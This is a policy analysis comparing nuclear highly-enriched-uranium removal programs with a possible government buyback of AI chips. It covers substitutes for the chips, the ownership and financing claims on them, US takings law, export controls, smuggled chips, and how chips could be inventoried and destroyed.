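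Chinese sellers would get less computing performance for their money than American ones. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the performance of an H100, and Epoch AI assumes that it costs around $20,000. A Chinese company that sold an H100 for $31,000 could buy about 0.8 H100-equivalents from Huawei. An American company could spend the same money on Nvidia's B300 and get about 2.6, because Epoch AI puts the B300's performance per dollar at 3.4 times that of the Huawei chip. The two chips may be equal in memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some work. Chinese sellers could also use the payment to buy more Nvidia chips from smugglers.

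Huawei may struggle to keep up even its current output. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside an AI chip. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how little of it comes from Chinese factories:

| Huawei's estimated chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 |
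| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled memory |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories probably won't match Taiwan's this decade. These controls are the nearest equivalent to the restrictions on HEU exports because they limit China's ability to replace the chips a buyer removes.

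They also give China a reason to build its own supply. In June 2026 the Chinese government was drafting a $295 billion plan for a national data center network with 80% domestic chips (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). The plan's target is 2028, but James expects limited chip production to hinder it. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to expand. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028.

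Huawei's chip output looks small mainly because Nvidia's is so large. If a supply limit cut Nvidia's 2026 output by 90% and didn't affect Huawei, Huawei's output would go from under 4% of Nvidia's to about 38%. The US government would be unlikely to accept that, so a limit strict enough to make a buyback's effect last would probably have to cover Chinese factories too.

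## What would owners lose, and could anything replace it?

The Venezuelan institute gave up fuel that had been idle for 35 years, whereas the seller of a working AI chip loses the use of it. But the nuclear programs also collected HEU that owners were using to run reactors or produce medical isotopes, and those owners needed a replacement before they could give it up.

### HEU that people were still using

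Hospitals use the isotope molybdenum-99 in millions of diagnostic procedures a year. Producers make it by putting small pieces of uranium in a reactor and extracting the isotope from what forms when the uranium atoms split. Around 2000, they used 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year, according to NTI. They now use none, because all the major producers have switched to LEU. The switch took longer than planned; participants at a 2012 international meeting had promised to finish it by 2015. Producers have to process more LEU to get the same amount of the isotope, but patients receive the same product.

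Research reactors are useful mainly for their neutrons, which scientists use to study materials, make isotopes and train students. Over 70 reactors worldwide have switched to less enriched fuel, according to FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*, a page by the operators of a German reactor. The American tally of 111 also includes reactors and isotope plants that shut down. If the two counts are comparable, up to about 40 sites closed instead of converting, though many of them were probably near the end of their working lives.

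### How a reactor can run on weaker fuel

A research reactor gets its neutrons by splitting U-235. LEU contains less U-235 per gram of uranium, so engineers have to pack more uranium into the same space:

uranium density needed = present density × present enrichment ÷ new enrichment

Suppose a reactor uses fuel with 1 gram of uranium per cubic centimetre, enriched to 93%. If the enrichment were just under 20%, the fuel would need about 4.7 grams per cubic centimetre to contain the same amount of U-235. A common research fuel, uranium silicide powder mixed with aluminium, can hold 4.8 grams, so it would be just dense enough. The reactor would actually need slightly more than 4.7 grams, because the additional U-238 absorbs some of the neutrons.

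If the new fuel fits, the operator replaces only the fuel and keeps the building, control rods and scientific instruments. The operator no longer needs the old HEU, so it can be removed.

### Kyoto, where the old fuel left first

The Kyoto University Critical Assembly is a very low-power reactor with three cores, in which researchers can rearrange the fuel to test different reactor designs. It ran on uranium enriched to 93% and 45%. More than 5,000 people have taken its graduate course in reactor physics since 1975 (Unesaki, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025, *Conversion of Kyoto University Critical Assembly (KUCA) to Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel*).

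The United States removed 45 kg of this HEU over three years, according to World Nuclear News' *Cooperative effort sees Japanese HEU transfer completed* (2022). That was between 0.8 and 1.7 significant quantities, depending on how much of it was the less enriched kind. It was therefore a more serious theft risk than the Venezuelan fuel, and people were still using it.

In the 2000s, the university concluded from a study that the assembly could keep its capabilities with LEU. One core, which uses water to slow its neutrons, could take silicide fuel in plates the same size as before. The other two use solid materials such as graphite or polyethylene, and needed a fuel that nobody had yet made. A Korean institute turned an alloy of uranium and molybdenum into fine powder. The French company Framatome then mixed and pressed the powder and encased it in aluminium, producing hundreds of pieces.

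The White House (2016) announced that the HEU would leave after the conversion, but it left first. All of it was in the United States by 2022, while the first LEU did not reach Kyoto until October 2024. NNSA (2024) attributes the difficulties to the design, transport and licensing of the new fuel.

The assembly had stopped operating in 2021. Japan's science ministry expected it to restart by March 2026, the end of the 2025 fiscal year (MEXT, 2024). But it did not run at all that year because of the fuel switch (Kurosaki, *Preface for the KURNS Progress Report 2025*, 2026). The last two cores had their new fuel by December 2025, but the restart still needed approval from Japan's nuclear regulator (NNSA, *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan*, 2025).

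The university therefore lost more than four years of use. NNSA says the new alloy fuel maintains the assembly's performance, but by then no reactor had run on a full core of it. The evidence came from calculations and experiments with sample pieces.

The institute's larger reactor, which switched to LEU in 2010, provides better evidence. It ran for 1,077 hours in the 2025 fiscal year, shortly before it retired. Japan's last HEU reactor, at Kindai University, is due to switch fuel before its HEU leaves, according to World Nuclear News' *Final Japanese research reactor to convert to LEU*. That order protects the owner but keeps the HEU on site longer.

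### FRM II, where the owner still needs HEU

The FRM II reactor near Munich is Germany's exception to the decline in the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The Technical University of Munich (TUM) runs it for its owner, the state of Bavaria. It began routine operation in 2005 and supplies neutrons for research, for making medical isotopes and for treating silicon for computer chips.

Its 2003 licence set a deadline of 31 December 2010 for switching to fuel enriched to at most 50%. The licence also allowed fuel with up to 3.2 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre at 93% enrichment, which is already a high density. This table uses the formula above and typical fuel densities to estimate how far enrichment could fall with each type of fuel without reducing the amount of U-235.

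| Fuel | Uranium per cubic centimetre | Enrichment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silicide powder in aluminium | 4.8 g | 62% |
| Uranium-molybdenum powder in aluminium | about 8 g | 37% |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum alloy | about 15 g | 20% |

Silicide could not meet even the 50% limit, so the plan depended on uranium-molybdenum powder. In late 2004, plates of this fuel swelled and burst in test reactors in the United States and Europe. Improved versions still did not perform well enough in tests around 2013. Researchers then concentrated on the solid alloy, which is harder to manufacture but dense enough for LEU.

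The federal and Bavarian governments postponed the deadline each time the fuel was not ready, first to the end of 2018. In December 2021 they agreed that the reactor would keep using HEU until its conversion, according to VGH München's *Verbandsklage auf atomaufsichtliches Einschreiten gegen Forschungsreaktor* (2024), a judgment by Bavaria's highest administrative court. In *Vereinbarung erlaubt Weiterbetrieb des Forschungsreaktors Garching mit hochangereichertem Uran*, BUND Naturschutz, the environmental group behind the lawsuit, calls the agreement a free pass with no binding date and accuses the university of stalling.

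The group lost its case. According to MLZ's *Judgment reasoning published* (2024), a statement by the research centre that operates the reactor's instruments, the court held that the 2010 deadline had lapsed because nobody could have met it. Germany's Federal Administrative Court rejected a further appeal in 2025. The duty to convert remains but applies only once a suitable fuel exists.

TUM chose the solid alloy in 2023, and two test plates have since survived irradiation in a Belgian reactor, as TUM's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* (2025) reports. In November 2026 Framatome announced the first two plates of the final size, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). They contain depleted uranium, which has less U-235 than natural uranium, so they test only the manufacturing process. A test assembly with LEU plates is due to be irradiated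 in 2028. Examining irradiated plates usually takes another one to two years, so a conversion before 2030 looks unlikely.

FRM II has produced no neutrons since 2020. The reactor first shut down because of the pandemic and then needed a new central component, and in January 2026 its operators could not give a restart date, according to dpa's *Sorgenkind in Garching* (2026). The shutdown is unrelated to the conversion, and scientists still want the reactor back. More than 230 attended a users' meeting in December 2025, according to MLZ's *Newsletter I/2026* (2026).

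The burst plates show a real technical obstacle, but the owner's conditions made it harder to overcome. The two governments had agreed that conversion should not significantly reduce performance. The new fuel elements must also have the same outer dimensions as the old ones, which avoids expensive changes to the reactor pool. On these terms, FRM II's operators expect to lose at most 10% of the neutron flux, averaged over all instruments. An owner willing to lose more performance, or to rebuild the core, could probably have lowered the enrichment sooner.

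The problem extends beyond Germany. Outside Russia, eight high-performance reactors still use HEU, and five of them are in the United States, which leads the removal effort. No reactor of this type has converted yet. NTI says designers can now build new high-performance reactors for LEU, but that does little for owners of existing ones. The nuclear programs have worked least well where owners most needed their material. Even a friendly government with a written deadline is still waiting for a substitute more than 15 years after the deadline.

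### How busy are installed chips?

Most chip owners resemble FRM II's users more than the Venezuelan institute. By early 2026, every type of AI chip available to rent without a long contract had sold out, according to SemiAnalysis. Customers who had secured such chips kept them even as prices rose. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

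Demand for AI chips was still strong in autumn 2026. On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, its finance chief and interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. She argued that cheaper AI increases demand for chips. The price of processing text with AI models had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while the weekly volume on one popular platform had grown 35-fold in a year. Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue rose 110% in a year, to $107.6 billion. Kress has an obvious interest in describing old chips as valuable, and some rents for newer chips fell sharply later that month.

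High rents show that customers want chips, but many of those chips may be underused. A company that fears a shortage may keep chips it is not using, and even a busy chip runs well below its maximum. The rate assumed earlier for an H100 in training is about 40% of its peak. Owners may therefore have some spare capacity they could give up with little loss, but a buyer cannot see it from outside, and in a shortage owners have reason to keep it as a reserve.

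Older chips mostly do less demanding work, such as answering users' questions with finished models. Pinsent Masons notes that this can free newer chips for training. If the older chips were removed, some of their work would move to newer ones, leaving less capacity for training. This might slow the leading developers slightly, but ordinary customers would also face higher prices or slower service.

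### The same chip can be harmless or dangerous

A hospital might use a single server with eight H100s to analyse scans, and a business might use an identical server to answer customers' emails. Neither could train a leading model, since repeating GPT-4's training on eight H100s would take about 200 years. A company that connected 1,250 such servers with fast links could repeat that training in about two months, using the same chips as the hospital.

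Quantity matters for uranium as well, since a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium are not enough for most bomb designs. But someone with a significant quantity already has the hardest part of a weapon to get, whatever their stated plans. Ten thousand chips are dangerous only if someone runs a harmful program on them. The program leaves no mark on the hardware, and the same chips could return to ordinary work the next day.

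Who owns a chip is also a poor guide to how it is used, because so many people rent. The owner may not know what a customer is doing with the chip, and a customer who owns none can rent thousands. A government that bought chips without asking how they were used would mostly pay to end harmless work.

Small owners are not automatically safe, however, since one or two servers may be enough to run a stolen or published model.

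LEU was such a good substitute because a reactor can run on uranium enriched to 20%, but a bomb made from it would need several hundred kilograms and be impractically large. Enriching uranium to 20% still takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a state with centrifuges could do the rest quickly, though a thief could not. No simple property of a chip separates its safe uses from its dangerous ones, so any replacement for a chip has to rely on other controls.

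### Newer chips in exchange for old ones

A government could replace an owner's old chips with newer ones that have better security features, such as location checks. The owner would lose no computing power and would probably save electricity. Leases can already allow similar swaps, and Pinsent Masons advises companies to check whether they may exchange older chips for newer models during the lease.

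Downtime could still make a swap expensive. By Kress's figures, a one-gigawatt AI data center earns nearly $50 billion a year, or about $4 billion a month. Large cloud companies needed about a month to get Nvidia's newest systems running, and about two months for the previous generation. An owner could replace the hardware in stages to avoid shutting down completely, but many of the newest systems need liquid cooling, which older buildings may lack. A gap of several years, like Kyoto's, would ruin most companies whose main business is renting out chips.

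A swap does little to remove the danger, because the new chips can also train models, and faster. If each new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, a one-for-one exchange would multiply total computing power by 2.5. To keep it constant, the government would have to give two new chips for every five old ones. The government would learn where the chips are, which helps against smuggling but does not stop the owner from misusing them. A swap is therefore more like moving HEU into a better-guarded building than replacing it with LEU.

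### Credits for supervised computing

Owners could instead trade their chips for credits to spend on computing time in a monitored data center. This would resemble how hospitals get molybdenum-99, since they buy the isotope from a supplier and never handle the uranium used to make it.

Credits would suit a university group that trains small models a few times a year, and the group would no longer have to maintain its own servers. They would suit a hospital less well if its patient data cannot leave the building. They would be useless to a company whose business is renting out chips.

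The credits would also have to promise hours on a particular type of chip, not an amount of money. At October 2025 contract prices, $10,000 would have rented an H100 for about 5,900 hours. By March 2026, it would have rented one for only about 4,300. An owner with dollar credits would have lost more than a quarter of their computing time within five months, while an owner who had kept the chips would have lost none.

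This option controls training better than a swap does. The data center operator can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and can stop a job that grows too large. Customers could try to hide a large training run by splitting it between several accounts or providers, so providers would need to verify identities and share records. Providers would find small-scale misuse much harder to notice, because running a dangerous model on a few chips looks much like any other work unless the provider can see what the model is producing.

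Total computing power would fall only if the provider served these customers from chips it already had. If it bought more chips to meet the demand, the program would move computing power somewhere easier to supervise but wouldn't reduce the total. Credits also make little sense for the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Most of them sell cloud computing themselves, so they would be supervising their own use.

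### Chips that only run existing models

The closest counterpart to low-enriched uranium (LEU) would be a chip that can run finished models but cannot help train a powerful new one. Many owners would lose almost nothing, since they only run models someone else trained. Others, such as a hospital that wants to adjust a model using its own scans, would lose something important, because that adjustment is a small form of training.

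Manufacturers could try to build chips for running large AI models but not training them, by limiting how fast each chip exchanges data with chips outside its own small group. A few chips could still run a large model together, but thousands could not combine their results quickly enough to train one efficiently. Manufacturers could also make the chips reject any model without an approved digital signature. This would help against stolen models, but it would let whoever approves the signatures decide which models people may run.

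Training and running a model use mostly the same arithmetic, so neither limit separates them completely. Developers also improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful answers. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work as running the model for a customer. Restricted chips could produce these attempts, or write training text for a smaller model, while a few unrestricted chips did the rest. The limit on data exchange would not stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists.

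Restricted chips would therefore preserve most of the benefit for many owners, but they would remove less of the danger than LEU does. The restrictions would also be easier to undo. Turning LEU back into weapons material takes an enrichment plant, but a chip's restrictions may depend on firmware that a skilled attacker can change. If one owner found a way around them, others could use the same method on every chip of that design.

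## Who could agree to sell?

Someone must have the authority to accept a replacement, even a suitable one. Governments controlled most of the nuclear material that removal teams collected, regardless of who ran the reactor. A single AI chip can have an owner, a lender and a customer in three different countries, and each may be able to block a sale.

### What governments ask for in return

A removal starts with an agreement between the government that holds the material and the one that wants it gone. For Soviet-supplied fuel, the United States usually paid, Russia took the fuel back, and the IAEA helped arrange the contracts. The host government has to let foreign specialists into the site and settle who would pay for an accident. Its regulator and those of any countries on the route must also approve the shipment.

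Cash payments like the one to Kazakhstan are unusual, and holders more often ask for help with something else. In 2002 the Vinča Institute near Belgrade had 48 kg of fresh HEU fuel, but Yugoslav officials were more worried about the thousands of corroding spent fuel rods there. The US government had no legal authority to pay for cleaning those up, so NTI promised up to $5 million for the work. The fresh fuel was flown to Russia that August.

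Ukraine got equipment and publicity in return for its HEU. At a 2010 summit in Washington, its new president, Viktor Yanukovych, promised to give up all of the material within two years. The United States offered replacement LEU and a new neutron source, costing about $70 million, for an institute in Kharkiv. The last of about 234 kg of HEU left Ukraine in March 2012. The neutron source alone cost about $300,000 per kilogram of HEU removed, seven times what Kazakhstan had received per kilogram.

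A holder can also reopen the bargain at the last moment. In November 2009 Libya stopped its final 5.2 kg of HEU from leaving for Russia after workers had packed it into casks. Leaked American cables show that Muammar Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained that Libya had not received the rewards it expected for giving up its weapons programs. The casks stayed in Libya, lightly guarded, for another month.

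### Universities and companies held HEU too

Many holders of HEU were not governments. Kyoto University and the Technical University of Munich ran reactors on it, and private companies used it to make medical isotopes. But they held it under much stricter laws than apply to chips. Until 1964, the US government owned all the enriched uranium in the country, and it can still revoke a private holder's licence and take the material back. In the European Union, the Euratom Treaty makes the European Atomic Energy Community the legal owner of civil HEU and gives the holder the right to use it.

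Nobody in the United States needs a licence just to own an AI chip. A government that wanted to collect chips would therefore start with much less control over privately held chips than it had over a university's uranium.

### Three governments that kept their uranium

State control makes a removal easier to arrange only if the state wants one. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and kept the HEU at Pelindaba, a research center near Pretoria. Armed men broke into Pelindaba in 2007, and President Obama later offered to help turn the material into reactor fuel. In a 2015 investigation for the Center for Public Integrity, Douglas Birch and R. Jeffrey Smith estimated that about 220 kg remained, or roughly eight significant quantities.

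President Jacob Zuma refused. South African officials called the HEU a national resource that might be useful for medical isotopes, and they resented pressure from a country that kept its own nuclear weapons. Yet South Africa's main research reactor had run on LEU since 2009. In 2011 the country sent back 6.3 kg of HEU in American-supplied spent fuel, but it would not give up its own HEU.

Belarus agreed and then changed its mind. In December 2010 it promised to give up all its HEU by 2012, and the United States offered technical and financial help. About 85 kg had already gone to Russia that autumn. Weeks after the promise, police beat and arrested people protesting against President Alexander Lukashenko's re-election, and the United States tightened its sanctions. Belarus suspended the deal in August 2011, blaming the sanctions. Estimates of its remaining HEU run from less than 100 kg to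 almost 300 kg.

Iran's stock is more worrying than either of these. When Israel and the United States began bombing in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have been unable to verify how much survived or where it is, and a new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more air strikes, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). The IAEA also does not know exactly where the uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters. A removal team would therefore have no reliable inventory to start from.

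Iran has repeatedly refused to send the uranium abroad. In June 2026 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran would accept only dilution on its own soil, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says only acceptable way to handle enriched uranium is dilution* (2026). In October Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the staff of Iran's top security council, gave ownership as the reason, calling the material the property of the Islamic Republic, for use only inside the country, according to the Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *Head of Iran's Security Council Says Enriched Nuclear Materials Will Not Leave* (2026). In November he said Iran had told Russia, the most likely destination, that not "a single atom" would leave.

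Araghchi was more open to a deal on 21 November. He called an agreement with the United States feasible as long as the uranium stayed in Iran for the country to use as it needed, according to Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha reported that he also ruled out settling the nuclear question separately. Under Iran's plan, the United States would first carry out its earlier commitments, then the Strait of Hormuz would reopen and talks on a final agreement would begin.

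Diluting the uranium to the level of power-plant fuel would gain much more time than diluting it to just under 20% enrichment.

The three governments refused mainly for reasons other than a low price. South Africa objected to the pressure, Belarus objected to sanctions, and Iran is using its uranium as leverage to end a war. A government might block a chip sale for similar reasons, even if the chips' private owner liked the price.

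### How many parties have a claim on one chip?

The company that uses a chip often cannot sell it without involving other parties. The table lists those that may have a stake in one chip and what a buyer might need from each.

| Party | Stake in the chip | What a buyer might need |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Legal title | Agreement to sell |
| Leasing company | Title to a chip that another company uses | Agreement to sell and an end to the lease |
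| Lender | Right to seize the chip if the borrower stops paying | Repayment, or a release of that right |
| Data center operator | Rent for space and power | Access, and often payment for the rest of the rental term |
| Cloud customer | Right to computing time | Refund or replacement capacity |
| Host government | Power over trade and security | Permission to move or transfer the chip |

CoreWeave, for example, has raised $2.3 billion using Nvidia H100s as collateral, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability*. Under American commercial law, a lender's claim on equipment normally survives a sale unless the lender agrees to release it. If a government bought such chips from CoreWeave without the lender's agreement, the lender could still have the right to seize them.

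A customer's promise can matter more to the lender than the chips. Nishball and colleagues describe a later $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave that depends on a contract with Meta. CoreWeave pays 5.9% interest on the fixed-rate part, compared with about 10% when it borrows without such backing. On the full $8.5 billion, that difference would be about $350 million a year. If CoreWeave sold the chips and could no longer serve Meta, the lender would lose the income that justified the low rate. A buyer would probably have to pay off the loan and persuade Meta to end its contract.

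Debt can also leave the owner with little reason to sell. Suppose a company borrows 75% of the price of a $31,000 H100 and repays the loan in equal parts over five years. It still owes $13,950 after two years. If the chip's market price has fallen by 30% a year, a sale brings in about $15,190. The owner keeps about $1,240 after repaying the loan and loses the chip's future income.

In other deals, the user doesn't own the chips. Tom's Hardware describes a reported $20 billion financing for Elon Musk's xAI, in which a separate company borrows about $12 billion, buys Nvidia chips and leases them to xAI. Nvidia was to invest $2 billion. Any sale of the chips would need that company's agreement, and probably its lenders' too. In another arrangement, Nvidia rents servers containing its own chips from their owner, the cloud company Lambda.

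Nvidia can have a further claim through its guarantees to smaller cloud companies, which typically last six years. It promises to rent their chips at agreed prices if nobody else will, and it takes part of any income above those prices. In an example by Nishball and colleagues, a customer pays $6.75 an hour, the guaranteed price is $3.68, and Nvidia gets 40% of the difference, or $1.23. Nvidia would lose this income if the chips were gone, but it might sell the replacements.

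Some cloud companies ask customers to prepay up to the full cost of a one-year contract. If the chips were sold, these customers would want their money back, but in a shortage a refund might not buy them the same computing time elsewhere.

The largest cloud companies are simpler sellers because they have paid for most of their chips from their own income. They have started to borrow more, but many of their bonds are backed by the company as a whole and give lenders no claim on particular chips. A buyer could reach a deal for a million chips with one of these companies more easily than a deal for 10,000 with a heavily indebted company.

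### Buying, taking or restricting chips in the United States

In a voluntary sale, the US government would need money from Congress and the agreement of everyone whose claim could block the transfer. Any of these claimants could hold out for a better price.

The government could avoid such holdouts by taking the chips. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets it take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this rule protects movable goods, in that case raisins, as well as land. The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because he had no such authority. Congress let a general power to requisition equipment for defence lapse in 1953, so a peacetime program would probably need a new law.

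Just compensation usually means the market price at the time of the taking and excludes the owner's expected profits. In the earlier example, an owner who expected rents to stay at $3.11 an hour wanted at least $39,000 for an H100. If the market price were $31,000, a court would probably award that amount, which is $8,000 less than the owner's minimum.

Taking chips could also be cheaper for the government than buying a large number on the market. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a tugboat when its own demand had pushed up the price of tugs. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for that increase. If a buyback drove up chip prices, the same reasoning might let the government exclude the increase from the compensation for chips it took.

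Lenders would have a good claim to part of the money. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took unfinished boats on which suppliers had legal claims, which made the claims unenforceable. The Supreme Court ruled that the suppliers were entitled to compensation.

Cloud customers would have a weaker case. During the First World War, the Omnia company had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A customer with a cheap long-term contract for computing time could lose it in the same way, without compensation.

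A government could also leave chips with their owners and limit how they are used, for example by banning very large training runs. Lenders would not need to release their claims on the chips, and the government might not have to pay. In 1942 the US government ordered most American gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for the war effort. The mine owners sued, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Company* (1958) the Supreme Court denied them compensation because the government had never taken over the mines.

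That ruling does not let the government impose every restriction without compensating owners. Courts now usually consider how much money the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. A complete ban on using AI chips would be much easier to challenge than a ban on large training runs, which would let owners use the chips for other work. Restrictions also need supervision, since the chips remain with people who could break the rules.

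Congress could combine the approaches by restricting some uses and offering to buy the chips of anyone who no longer wanted them. If a restriction cut rents by 40%, the more pessimistic owner in the earlier example would accept as little as $9,800, down from $25,300. But owners would see the offer as much less voluntary, and some would sue.

### What can Washington do about chips abroad?

The US government cannot use the Fifth Amendment route to take a privately owned chip in Malaysia. It would need the owner's agreement or the Malaysian government's help. It does claim authority over American technology abroad, and its export rules can apply when someone ships a chip from the United States, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within the same foreign country.

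The Commerce Department extended these rules in November 2026 because companies in China could not import certain chips but could rent them in third countries. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that remotely supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

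The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and also covers transfers within those five countries. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a licence.

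These controls apply to transactions and do not transfer ownership. A company in Singapore that keeps using its existing chips as before would not have to give them up, but selling them to another Singaporean company could require an American licence. The US government can therefore influence who buys used chips in these countries, but it cannot make anyone sell. The rule might still make some owners more willing to sell, especially those who had planned to expand by serving Chinese customers.

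Enforcement will depend partly on what companies know about their customers. The data center requirement applies when an exporter or another covered party knows that the chips will serve the restricted companies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The rule requires careful checks, including checks of indirect ownership, but a customer can use front companies to hide its identity.

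The department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. These threats put pressure on host governments, which can inspect buildings and seize goods under their own laws. This is closer to the bargaining over uranium than an offer to individual owners would be. However, Ukraine got new equipment for cooperating, while these countries face penalties if they don't cooperate. Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five countries, which may make their governments less willing to help.

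### How Chinese ownership changes the bargain

A chip in Malaysia is harder to buy back if its owner is Chinese. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, according to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring. Unlike an American company, which could order a new chip, such a company cannot count on replacing one it sells, so it would probably want more than the market price.

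The US government has also let some chips into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a general presumption against certain exports with case-by-case decisions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy covered chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, with a 25% fee going to the US government. Congress might reasonably ask why the government should collect $7,750 when a $31,000 chip goes to China and then pay $31,000 to get it back.

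The Chinese government would probably have to agree as well. It wants more domestic computing power, so it would have little reason to let companies sell chips to Washington unless the United States gave up chips too. The two governments would then have to agree on the size of each side's reduction.

If each side gave up the same number of chips, the side with more would benefit. At the end of 2025, the five largest American cloud companies had about 15.1 million H100-equivalents, while Chinese firms had about 1.7 million, including smuggled chips, a ratio of about 9 to 1. If each side gave up a million, the ratio would rise to about 20 to 1. If each gave up 10%, the ratio would stay the same, but the Americans would lose about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese about 170,000. China might reject equal numbers and American companies might reject equal percentages, whatever the price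 per chip.

### Why would someone with smuggled chips stay away?

Offering smuggled chips for sale reveals who has them, so a holder has to consider more than the price. American export law can also make it an offence to buy, sell, store or transport a chip knowing that it was exported illegally. Criminal violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Without special permission, even selling such a chip to the US government could be another violation.

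If the holder has n chips, the lowest price per chip they would accept is roughly:

minimum price = value of keeping one chip + (added chance of punishment × cost of punishment) ÷ n

Suppose keeping an H100 is worth $31,000 to its holder, coming forward adds a 20% chance of punishment, and the holder would pay $10 million to avoid being punished. The holder would want $2 million to compensate for the added risk, regardless of how many chips they sell. Someone with 100 chips would therefore want $51,000 for each, while someone with a single server of eight chips would want $281,000 for each. A price high enough to attract small holders would be far more than large holders would need.

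A promise not to prosecute would reduce this problem, but the holder might not believe it. The Commerce Department and the Justice Department would both have to make the promise, and neither could bind foreign prosecutors. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Holders may also fear their suppliers, since investigators can use a chip's serial number to trace its first buyer and, from there, the smugglers.

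In China, where holding these chips is legal, a domestic buyback would carry less risk for owners than an American one. But a company that smuggled chips presumably needed them, and it could not openly order more.

Immunity could also make smuggling more profitable by giving smugglers a safe final customer. The government could limit this by checking serial numbers and paying only for chips that left the factory before it announced the program. Smugglers would then have no reason to bring in new chips for the buyback, but they could still sell their old ones to the government and spend the money on newer chips for other customers.

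## Which parts of the nuclear programs would still work for chips?

Nuclear removal teams check serial numbers before they move anything, and a chip buyer could do the same. Other parts of the nuclear programs depend on properties that chips lack.

| Feature | Does it work for chips? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory before payment | Yes | Chips have serial numbers, and a short test shows whether they work |
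| Priority for the most dangerous holdings | With changes | The danger depends on how many chips work together and on what they run |
| Replacement offered with removal | For some owners | No safe substitute does everything the old chip did |
| Custody records | With changes | Records would be reliable from pickup onward but patchy before it |
| Independent inspection | With changes | Inspectors must check use as well as quantity |
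| Verified disposal | Yes, by destruction | Shredding is permanent but leaves almost nothing to sell |
| Supplier take-back terms | For new chips only | New contract terms do not bind chips already sold |

### Counting, tracking and destroying chips

In Venezuela, the visiting team inventoried the reactor about a month before anyone packed the fuel. A chip buyer could read each serial number, compare it with the manufacturer's sales records and run a short test to confirm that the chip reaches its rated speed. The inventory would have to cover every chip the owner has, or the owner could sell the idle ones and keep the rest. If the buyer paid $31,000 each for a set of chips and three in ten had been idle, each active chip would effectively cost about $44,300.

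Inspectors would not have to test every chip. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips but 1% of them are dummies. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one dummy is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 0.1% were dummies, inspectors would need to test about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

Custody records show who held an item at each stage. For chips, seals and serial numbers would work from pickup onward, much as they do for a fuel cask, but the earlier history often has gaps. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could fill some of them because, according to Nvidia, it lists a company's chips by location and flags anomalies. Converge Digest reports that the software is free and also runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. On those older chips, however, it lacks the signed reports that would prove a chip's identity. Nvidia describes the software as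 optional and says its chips have no hardware tracking, so most owners can decline to install it.

Destroying a chip is easier to verify than diluting uranium. Inspectors can test a sample, watch the rest being shredded and check off the serial numbers, and nobody can rebuild the chips. But chips have no counterpart to downblending, which turns weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel, so the buyer would have almost nothing left to sell.

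### Adapting inspections and priorities

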